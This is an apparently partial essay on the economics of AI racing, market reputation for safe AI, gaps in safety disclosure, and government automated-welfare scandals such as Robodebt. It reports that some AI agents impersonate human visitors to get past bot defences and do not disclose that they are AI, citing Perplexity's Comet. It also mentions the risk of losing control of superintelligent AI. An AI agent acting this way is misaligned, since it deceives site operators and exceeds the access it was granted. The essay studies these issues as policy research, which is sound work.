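More safety spending also reduces risk less than one might expect. When Gan raises the share every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs respond to the lower danger by moving everything else into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4.1%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues from the safety-spending result that the accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

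If the three labs published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow down, because none could get ahead and speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance a shared frontier that depends on the average effort of all three, so a lab would gain only a third of the time it would gain by working alone. Since each lab also counts only a third of the danger, it would then weigh speed against danger just as the common rule does. Gan adds that labs would fall short of this in practice, because they would publish late, keep some research private and inform foreign competitors.

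Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that they choose that share. Gan therefore assumes the racing speed and derives the slower speed under a common rule. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value for the head start would make labs race at the assumed speed.

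The model also includes only the labs' own gains and losses. It omits the benefits customers would get from better AI, which are a reason to go faster, and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the labs, which are a reason to go slower. Sixty-nine months would suit the labs as a group, but the best length of time for everyone else could be shorter or longer.

### Racing towards something nobody wants

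*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Unlike the labs in Gan's model, each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

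Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A firm can be better off staying in the race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well, every firm loses 200 if it goes badly, and the chance of it going badly is 40%. The winner's expected gain is 60 and its expected loss is 80, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while others continue still expects to lose 80. If it stays in with a one-in-five chance of winning and does not change the danger, it expects to lose only 68 (80 minus a fifth of 60).

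A chief executive in this position could sincerely warn that AGI is dangerous and ask the government to restrain the whole industry, while spending billions to build AGI. The model does not prove that any particular executive is sincere, because one who wanted rules that hamper smaller rivals might say the same things.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can do. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's scenario, rivals also slow down when one lab slows down a lot, but not by as much. If the prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

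### When rivals can restrain each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good.

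If the danger is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to continue whatever its rival does, as in the original game, where a firm that rushed while its rival was careful got 8. If the danger is high, each wants to stop if the other does too, as in the version where that firm got 5. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei fit both situations. In both versions, the firms would rather both be careful and get 6 each than both rush and get 3 each, but in the original, either firm would still break a promise to be careful.

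In the high-danger case, firms that can see each other's actions clearly have good reason to stop, because each knows that if it halts, its rival will notice at once and want to halt too. If the rival would be slow to notice, it may carry on for so long that stopping first is not worthwhile, and both firms may race until there is a disaster. They may also do so if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection is not always better, because a firm that expects to learn quickly of its rival's halt may wait for the rival to stop first, while the rival may be waiting too.

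In a later, more flexible model by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can slow down, pause and restart whenever they like. Knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can avoid all risk by advancing only as fast as the knowledge does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

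In one of their examples, each unit of progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. Compared with pacing, racing alone therefore adds 1 to the growth rate of a firm's profit. If both race, each gains only 0.5, because the rival's progress cancels half the benefit. These figures set two thresholds for the danger, which is measured as a rate over the whole course of a race:

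- Below 0.5, the extra profit outweighs the danger even when both firms race, so they cannot sustain pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Either outcome can last.
- Above 1, a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing by both is no longer stable.

The middle range exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If it did not, the two thresholds would be the same.

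Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its most capable models until it releases them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, the firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce this problem.

This appears to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in that older model choose their safety levels only once, so they can use information only to judge whether they need to take risks. Firms that can change speed at any time can use the same information to detect a broken promise and respond. The labs in Gan's model also choose only once, which may partly explain why they race at a level of danger that might make more flexible firms hold back.

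### The assumptions behind the races

Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) test whether people behave as race models predict. Changes to companies' published safety rules are more direct evidence. Whether the models apply to AI companies depends on three features of the industry.

This argument requires a large reward for being ahead. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes. Gan's results depend heavily on how much a head start counts. If it counts for half as much, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If it counts for twice as much, the labs put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the probability rises to 81%. A market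 in which customers can easily switch to next month's better model would be closer to the case where a head start counts for less.

The race models also assume that safety work slows development. Armstrong and colleagues build this in by subtracting safety from capability, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do so by having both draw on the same resources. The assumption is plausible for months of testing before a release, but less so for work on features that customers pay for, such as reliability, because a company that skips that work may fall behind. The models therefore suggest that competition reduces the kinds of safety work that delay a product without making it easier to sell, not that it reduces safety in general.

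Finally, in most versions of the argument, competitors have to share the harm, which encourages each firm to take risks because part of the damage falls on others. Not every race depends on this. In another model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, but that developer still gains speed and avoids the cost of precautions. When Gan's labs count all the danger they create, the probability of catastrophe is still 33%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

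Shared harm also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. The firms Fudenberg and Koh describe slow down together because a disaster would end both their businesses, and the labs Gan describes would accept a common rule for the same reason. A hiring program that rejects good applicants or a claims tool that delays operations doesn't threaten the survival of the companies that make it, so it doesn't give them this reason to cooperate.

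## The case that markets reward safe and ethical AI

In race models, caution slows a company down and loses it sales, but Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thinks it can win them. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she argued in an interview for WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, and she compared publishing a model's faults to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. If enough customers prefer safer products, a careless company's lost sales work like the penalty for haste in the two-firm game, without a regulator having to impose it.

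The argument begins with buyers' self-interest. A bank will suffer if the chatbot on its website invents an interest rate or reveals a stranger's balance, so it has good reason to pay for a more reliable one. Research on making models follow instructions and resist misuse therefore also makes them easier to sell. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, found "synergies" between the company's safety work and what businesses want. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn.

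A company also has more to lose as its reputation becomes more valuable. In August 2025 Anthropic told investors that its revenue could reach as much as $70 billion in 2028. A scandal that drove customers away would endanger that revenue, whereas the founders of an unknown start-up could close it and try something else.

Employees can punish a careless company too. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and according to Kahn they left partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. OpenAI lost skilled people, who then built a serious competitor. Researchers who can train the most capable models are scarce, so they can do more damage by resigning than most workers can, and developers have to care what they think.

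### How repeat custom can protect quality

Buyers cannot inspect most AI systems before they pay, but the same is true of restaurant meals and car repairs, many of which are good. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court can enforce. They assumed that managers care only about wealth. In their model, buyers discover the quality after using the product and immediately tell one another, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future sales of anything that buyers cannot check in advance.

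Even the threat of losing future sales fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, because the firm then earns nothing extra from those sales. Klein and Leffler conclude that buyers have to pay a premium above cost. The firm keeps its promise as long as the future premiums are worth more to it today than the one-time gain from cheating.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, works out how prices have to rise with quality to prevent cheating. The 1980 working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, has a simple formula for the case in which buyers discover the truth after one period:

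price = *c*(*q*) + *r* × [*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)]

Here *c*(*q*) is the cost of providing the promised quality, *c*(*q*₀) is the cost of the lowest quality the firm could sell, and *r* is the interest rate per period. The premium is the interest rate times the money the firm would save by cheating.

Suppose a carefully tested AI service costs $100 per customer per year to provide, a careless one that looks the same costs $60, and the interest rate is 5%. Cheating saves $40, so the premium is 5% of that, or $2, and the price is $102. A firm that cheats makes $42 in the first year and nothing afterwards. An honest firm makes $2 every year, starting now, which is also worth $42 today. At any higher price, honesty is more profitable.

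The premium grows when cheating is hard to detect. Shapiro gives the example of safety features, which buyers may not be able to judge even after purchase. The formula then divides the interest rate by the chance that buyers discover the true quality in a given period.

| Chance that buyers discover careless work in a given year | Premium needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 | $102 |
| 10% | $20 | $120 |
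| 1% | $200 | $300 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $2,100 |

Reputation should therefore work well against faults that customers notice within weeks. Klein and Leffler add that a good reputation costs less to sustain when people buy often, as they do with AI subscriptions that renew monthly. It also costs less when a firm sells many products and customers who find one bad avoid the rest. A company such as Google would then risk losing income from its other products, as well as from its chatbot, if the chatbot behaved badly.

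Markets can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that better firms have more customers even when people can only partly judge a product after using it, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But rewards that arrive late are weaker. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that sellers who must choose their quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed.

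None of these economists presents reputation as a complete substitute for regulation. If a law in the example banned any service that cost less than $80 to provide, cheating would save only $20 and every premium in the table would halve. Shapiro finds that the best minimum standard generally excludes some products that people would have bought, because buyers who want high quality gain from the lower premiums. Klein and Leffler think government standards may be cheaper where contracts are costly to write and cheating is very profitable, though they point out that people who wanted the cheaper product are worse off.

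### What business customers choose

If the theory is right, people should pay most for a trusted name when a bad product would do the most harm. Klein and Leffler offer a little evidence from American drugstores, where unbranded products had 7% of the market for regular aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Parents who might buy the cheap version for themselves apparently paid for the brand when buying for a child.

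Some AI customers seem to behave similarly. Nick Johnston, who leads Salesforce's technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt its model, Claude, was more secure. The pressure came especially from customers in finance and health care, where a leak or an error is expensive. Johnston gave no figures, and Salesforce is Anthropic's business partner, but his account is direct testimony that safety influenced a purchase.

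Market shares are harder to interpret. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third in 2025, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. Data that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in mid-2025 also put Anthropic ahead in sales to businesses that build products on their models, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

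These figures do not show that customers chose Claude because it was safe, and Kahn mostly credits its performance, especially at coding. The design software company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Customers were paying more for Claude than they would have for its rivals, but Kahn says this is because they will pay for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks. He thinks that willingness could fade as models become more alike. A survey could separate the motives by offering buyers the same model at different prices and with different safety records.

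The customers Kahn describes mainly wanted protection for themselves. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says many customers choose Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. That is a preference for what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. A claims program that strictly followed an insurer's instructions would satisfy this preference even if it treated patients badly.

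Some safeguards protect both customers and the public. Kahn reports that many business customers think it is harder to make Claude explain how to build a bioweapon, reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. A company that buys Claude to avoid leaks or public embarrassment also helps pay for safeguards against bioweapons.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders rely on competition among developers, as well as on customers, to encourage safer AI. Fortune (2025) reports that Dario Amodei contrasts a "race to the bottom", in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks, with a "race to the top", in which they compete to build safer systems. Anthropic was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and it hoped other developers would do the same. It also shares safety research,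 including work on interpretability, which tries to explain why a model produces its output.

Dubach lays out the reasoning behind this strategy in *Two Anthropics*. A developer that cares about safety has to build some of the most capable models, because otherwise companies that care less will set the industry's standards. Success lets it hire the best alignment researchers and gives its policy advice more weight. It can also publish its safety practices, and rivals that see them working will copy them. Once rivals adopt the practices, following them no longer puts the first company at a disadvantage.

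Amodei says that Anthropic has often led and caused other companies to follow, though "not always", since it has sometimes followed them. He was responding to the host of a Council on Foreign Relations event, who had raised the cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of its mission was all marketing (transcript from The Singju Post). Dubach objects that similar safety policies at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators.

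The timing of recent changes fits Dubach's objection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Developers can also copy a rival's policy document without practising the restraint it describes. The index judges that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

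In Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026), Amodei describes the commercial pressure on the company as "incredible" and admits that its safety work makes the pressure harder to bear. If customers paid for all of that work, it would ease the pressure instead.

Supporters of light regulation make a related case. In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) supports new governance only where there is a clear market failure or uncertainty about the rules is preventing important development. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, also for Cato, Londoño (2026) describes it as a path towards an industry standard and "in many ways a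 positive step", but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A shared standard could make reputation a stronger incentive by giving buyers a way to compare companies.

Buyers would have to see test results to compare AI models. Londoño argues in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that the White House's voluntary framework for testing models, which the government has not published, won't reassure anyone. He adds that the White House has not explained what the framework is meant to achieve. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, by BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses, calls for standards, transparency and independent evaluation.

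Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, takes the opposite side from Londoño on the larger question and wants a way to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. The two could agree that a given scheme would inform buyers well and still disagree about whether informed buyers are enough.

### Whether anyone sees the failures

Buyers can punish a careless company only if they find out about its failures and know which company to blame. Researchers led by the University of Cambridge examined what developers disclose for the 2025 AI Agent Index. They studied 30 leading AI agents, using public information and correspondence with the developers, and recorded 45 facts about each. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main results as of the end of 2025:

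- The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests.
- For 23 agents, there were no data from third-party testing.
- Only four agents had a system card of their own, a formal document on how the agent behaves and what risks it poses.
- Developers or others had published known security incidents or concerns for only five.

Companies that disclose nothing publicly may still test their agents carefully, and large customers may see the results under a confidentiality agreement. One might expect business customers to demand more information, so private disclosure might explain why it was missing from 63% of the safety-related fields for business agents but only 43% for chatbots. Private disclosure helps the customers who receive it, but does little for smaller firms with less bargaining power and nothing for journalists or job applicants.

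Leon Staufer, who led the update, noted that developers disclosed much more about their agents' capabilities than about their safety. Buyers who compare agents using public information will therefore mostly compare capability, and when they do, a company that spends longer on testing loses sales.

Customers can also blame the wrong company. Outside China, almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer may not know whether an error came from the model or from the software around it. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot identify who made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. Reputation then creates an externality, because each firm bears only part of the losses caused by its own carelessness.

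Outside evaluators can find faults that customers would miss. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines what happens after evaluators find them. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models, of which 211 concerned an identifiable model or developer and a possible hazard that developers' own safety frameworks would recognise. Of these 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

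The researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company for 154 of the 179 (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure is a better measure of how much buyers can learn than of how many problems remained, because the companies may have fixed many of these problems without announcing it. Outsiders can't tell a company that quietly fixes a fault from one that ignores it, so the quiet fix doesn't improve the company's reputation.

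Some bad findings may never become public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses arrangements in which evaluators work inside a developer and see confidential material. An exit clause can encourage a developer to take part by letting it block publication of bad results. The public would then learn only that the review took place. Attentive buyers could treat the missing results as a warning, but they would not know how serious the faults were.

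Developers sometimes accept more scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish it without their approval. The report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. Still, the market view would predict that competitors would agree to a report they could not veto if refusing made a company look bad.

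### Disasters larger than the company

Outside testing is especially important for rare disasters, because customers learn almost nothing about them from ordinary experience. A developer whose carelessness creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one. A careful rival would have the same clean record, so customers who judged by results could not tell the two apart. The last row of Shapiro's premiums describes this case, in which buyers would have to pay $2,100 for a service that costs $100 to provide.

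A separate problem is that a catastrophe could do far more damage than the developer is worth. Suppose a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance of happening each year would cost the world $10 trillion, the developer is worth $200 billion, and precautions costing $1 billion a year would remove the danger. The precautions would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm each year. But the company can lose no more than its full value, so they would save its owners at most an average of $200 million a year. Owners who care only about money would refuse to pay for them, even if they knew a catastrophe would destroy the company. Insurance could change this calculation, but only if someone could cover losses on that scale.

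Even perfectly informed customers would not solve the problem, because a low risk of catastrophe is a public good. A customer who switched to the careful developer would pay its higher price in full but get only a tiny share of the benefit.

Reputation is a better safeguard against disasters that give visible warnings. If tests or minor accidents reveal the danger early, customers and employees can leave while the company still has plenty to lose. Competitors might also press a careless developer to improve, because a catastrophe at one company could bring severe restrictions on all of them.

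### People who are not customers

In both reputation models, quality means whatever the buyer wants. An insurer can save money when its claims program wrongly denies claims, so a developer could earn a better reputation among insurers by reducing payouts in ways that harm patients. Giving buyers better information would make this problem worse.

Public anger can sometimes change what the buyer wants. If a newspaper reports that a supermarket's hiring program rejects qualified applicants from one part of town, the supermarket may cancel the contract to protect its reputation, and the developer's employees may complain. But somebody first has to notice the pattern, which an applicant cannot do from a single rejection, and then trace it to the program and persuade people to care.

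Someone harmed by an AI agent on the open web may not realise that an AI was responsible, and may blame a person or nobody. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in the Index had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. At least six used code and internet addresses that imitate a human visitor to get past websites' defences against bots.

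Amazon detected Perplexity's Comet using its services without identifying itself as an AI agent, and threatened legal action. Amazon was not acting as Perplexity's customer, but unlike most third parties, it had technical staff who could examine its web traffic and lawyers who could pursue a complaint.

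## The case that private ownership is not the cause

Some writers accept that automated systems harm people who neither buy nor sell them, and that AI developers rush, but doubt that private ownership explains either problem. Government agencies have run software that did similar harm. Too little competition might be to blame instead, and governments might race as hard as companies.

### Government systems that accused the wrong people

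Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from people who, it said, had been overpaid welfare. Employees of the Department of Human Services conceived the scheme, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Cabinet approved it as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department hired private debt collectors and, later, consultants, but no company owned the scheme.

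The software divided the income an employer had reported to the tax office evenly across the fortnights in the period, then compared the result with what the person had declared. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owed nothing. It could then add a 10% penalty.

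Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years, and people had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

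The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The method made the debts unlawful, so some of these people may have owed a smaller amount. The government agreed to cancel the debts, refund what it had collected and pay a further A$112 million.

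In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The total cost to the government is more than A$2.4 billion, according to the article. Most of that appears to be the A$1.763 billion in debts that the government had no right to claim.

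*The ghost of robodebt* (University of Sydney, 2025) describes A$4.31 billion in unlawfully calculated welfare debts, in addition to those from Robodebt. These debts affected almost three million Australians, who had already repaid about 91% of the money. The government has to recalculate every debt.

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefits fraudsters. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) found that officials had demanded a whole year's benefits back over small errors, and it held ministers, parliament and the courts responsible. The tax administration also ran a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the model unlawfully used nationality as an indicator. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and later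 counts were higher. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency commissioned the MiDAS system, and a private contractor, Fast Enterprises, built it. From October 2013 the agency used it to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often without human review, with penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits. When the agency later checked about 22,000 fully automated findings, it reversed 93% of them. In under two years the state wrongly accused around 40,000 people. It refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement.

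### Whether the victims lacked a say

In all three countries, an agency tried to recover money from people who could do little to object. The insurer with the cheap claims tool was in much the same position, except that a public treasury paid for these systems. These cases therefore fit the claim that automated systems serve whoever pays for them, if that includes governments, but not an explanation that depends on shareholders.

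One possible common cause is that the people affected had no say. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the department had not consulted any outside group with an interest in welfare about how Robodebt would affect people. Its 57 recommendations include that the government consult advocacy groups before it changes the social security system, give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, and let independent experts examine the algorithms. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit such systems. None of these measures depends on who owns the software, so all of them could apply to a private insurer.

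However, the victims of Robodebt had some ways to object, and the department resisted them for years. The main association of Australian welfare charities explained the faults of averaging to the minister in December 2016. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and kept using the method on everyone else, which was easier because the rulings were unpublished. In 2019, when one woman took her case to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It stopped using averaging only after the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that the method could not prove a debt.

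The victims could also vote, as could everyone who approved of the crackdown. The Commission called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism" and found it on both sides of politics. Having a say protects people only if somebody has to act on it, and for most of those four years nobody had to.

These scandals show that public ownership is not enough to protect people, but private ownership could still affect how often such harm occurs. A fair test would compare error rates in public and private systems that do similar work. Scandals can't provide that comparison, and they may make governments look worse than companies because official inquiries can force governments to reveal their failures. The Australian government gave the Commission more than 958,000 documents. A company whose claims tool made the same mistakes might settle a few complaints privately and leave almost no record.

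### Whether more competitors would help

Another argument is that companies are the problem because of their size. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that a few companies control the computing power, data and distribution that AI depends on, and use that position to shape markets and public policy. It also stresses that many people do not choose to use AI, but are subject to it because their employer, landlord or government uses it on them.

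In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Acemoglu and Johnson reject the idea that technology develops along a fixed path. They argue that whoever has power over investment chooses the direction of technology, and that the leading technology companies have favoured automation and surveillance over tools that would make workers more productive. They support breaking up large technology companies, but do not expect this alone to redirect innovation. They also want workers and other groups to have enough power to influence what companies build.

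More competitors would help a customer who dislikes a chatbot's ads or prices, because the customer could switch to another. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, point out that how well competition works depends on whether buyers can judge quality. They think it could work well for schools, where parents can often judge quality, but less well for hospitals, where patients often can't tell whether the hospital has withheld care to save money.

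Competition gives suppliers a reason to please whoever chooses between them. Hart and colleagues consider letting convicts choose between private prisons, and conclude that the prisons might attract them by tolerating drugs and gangs, or even by making escape easy. This would please the convicts but harm people living nearby. If judges chose instead, the prisons would cater to judges, some of whom might prefer harsh conditions.

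The same applies to programs that screen tenants for landlords. Suppose one rejects 10% of good tenants. If four more companies start selling such programs, they will compete to please landlords. Rejected tenants can't switch to another program because they aren't the customers.

Still, variety could help good tenants find somewhere to live. If five landlords use the same program, and it wrongly rejects the same 10% of good tenants each time, those tenants are rejected by all five. If each landlord uses a different program with the same error rate, and the errors are unrelated, only one good tenant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same, but almost every good tenant is accepted by at least one landlord. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because programs that learn from similar records tend to make similar mistakes.

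Breaking up large companies could also weaken their influence over the laws that protect outsiders. But in most of the race models, adding developers makes the race more dangerous. A policy aimed at reducing market power could therefore help customers, do little for rejected tenants, and increase the risk of a catastrophe.

### When governments are the competitors

If governments took over the most advanced AI projects, companies within a country would no longer have to race each other, but the countries might. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of three risks in a race between the United States and China. Either country could lose the race or provoke a war, perhaps a nuclear one, if its rival feared that AI was about to upset the balance of power. Humanity could also lose control of AI far more capable than people.

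A race between governments works much like a race between companies, but the stakes may be higher. A company that comes second loses sales, whereas a government might think that coming second means domination by an enemy. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials who believe this might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a race with very high enmity. It is also harder to restrain, because governments have no authority above them to impose rules, as companies do.

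Public ownership wouldn't ensure that AI serves humanity. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A government laboratory, like a private one, has a funder whose interests may differ from those of people in other countries.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build advanced AI for the sake of safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would let the United States build it first without attacking and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether such AI would do what people intend.

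They also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed some exports of advanced chips to China, which would be odd in an all-out race. Much of the lobbying that presents AI as a race comes from the American technology industry. This weakens the argument that rivalry between states makes private ownership irrelevant, because if companies exaggerate a foreign threat to win lighter rules, their commercial interests help to create the rivalry.

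Governments have some reasons for caution that companies lack. A government has to answer for the deaths of its citizens, though it may care less about deaths abroad. Rivals can also share safety methods without giving up the race. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control. Governments might well race, but nationalising AI companies would not make a race certain. The result would depend partly on how many countries had a serious chance of winning.

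### What ownership changes

Public ownership did not prevent Robodebt and might not prevent an arms race. Hart and colleagues ask the more useful question of what ownership changes. In their model, a government can run a service, such as a prison, itself or pay a contractor to run it. The prison's manager can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cutting costs also lowers quality, for example if the manager hires guards with less training, and no contract can cover every such decision.

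A contractor can cut costs without approval and keep the savings, while the government suffers the loss of quality. To earn more for an improvement, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both cost cuts and improvements, so the government can refuse a cut that does too much damage. But the manager gets a smaller share of any gain, because the government can hire a replacement and keep some of the ideas. Public managers therefore put less effort than contractors into improvements as well as harmful cost cuts.

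Effort *e* saves *c*(*e*) and reduces quality by *b*(*e*), while effort *i* produces improvements worth *β*(*i*) after their costs. A prime mark means the extra amount from one more unit of effort. Each unit of effort costs 1.

- The best result for everyone together requires *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*) = 1.
- The contractor stops where *c*′(*e*) = 1 and *β*′(*i*)/2 = 1, ignoring the damage and counting half the improvement.
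- The public manager stops where (*λ*/2) × [*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*)] = 1 and (*λ*/2) × *β*′(*i*) = 1. Here *λ* is the share of the gains that the government could not get without this particular manager.

The table applies these conditions to invented figures: *c*(*e*) = 20√*e*, *β*(*i*) = 20√*i* and *λ* = 0.5. Each entry is everyone's combined net gain compared with the case where the manager changes nothing.

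| Quality lost per $1 saved | Contractor | Public manager | Contractor, no scope to improve quality | Public manager, no scope to improve quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 155 | 79 | 80 | 35 |
| $0.50 | 75 | 55 | 0 | 11 |
| $0.90 | −5 | 44 | −80 | 0.4 |
| $2.00 | −225 | 44 | −300 | 0 |

The contractor does better when cutting costs does little damage, as in rubbish collection. The public manager does better when the damage is nearly as large as the saving, especially if there is little room to improve quality. Hart and colleagues exclude cases like the one in the last row, where the damage exceeds the saving, though they say the model could easily include them. Critics of AI companies often worry about such cases.

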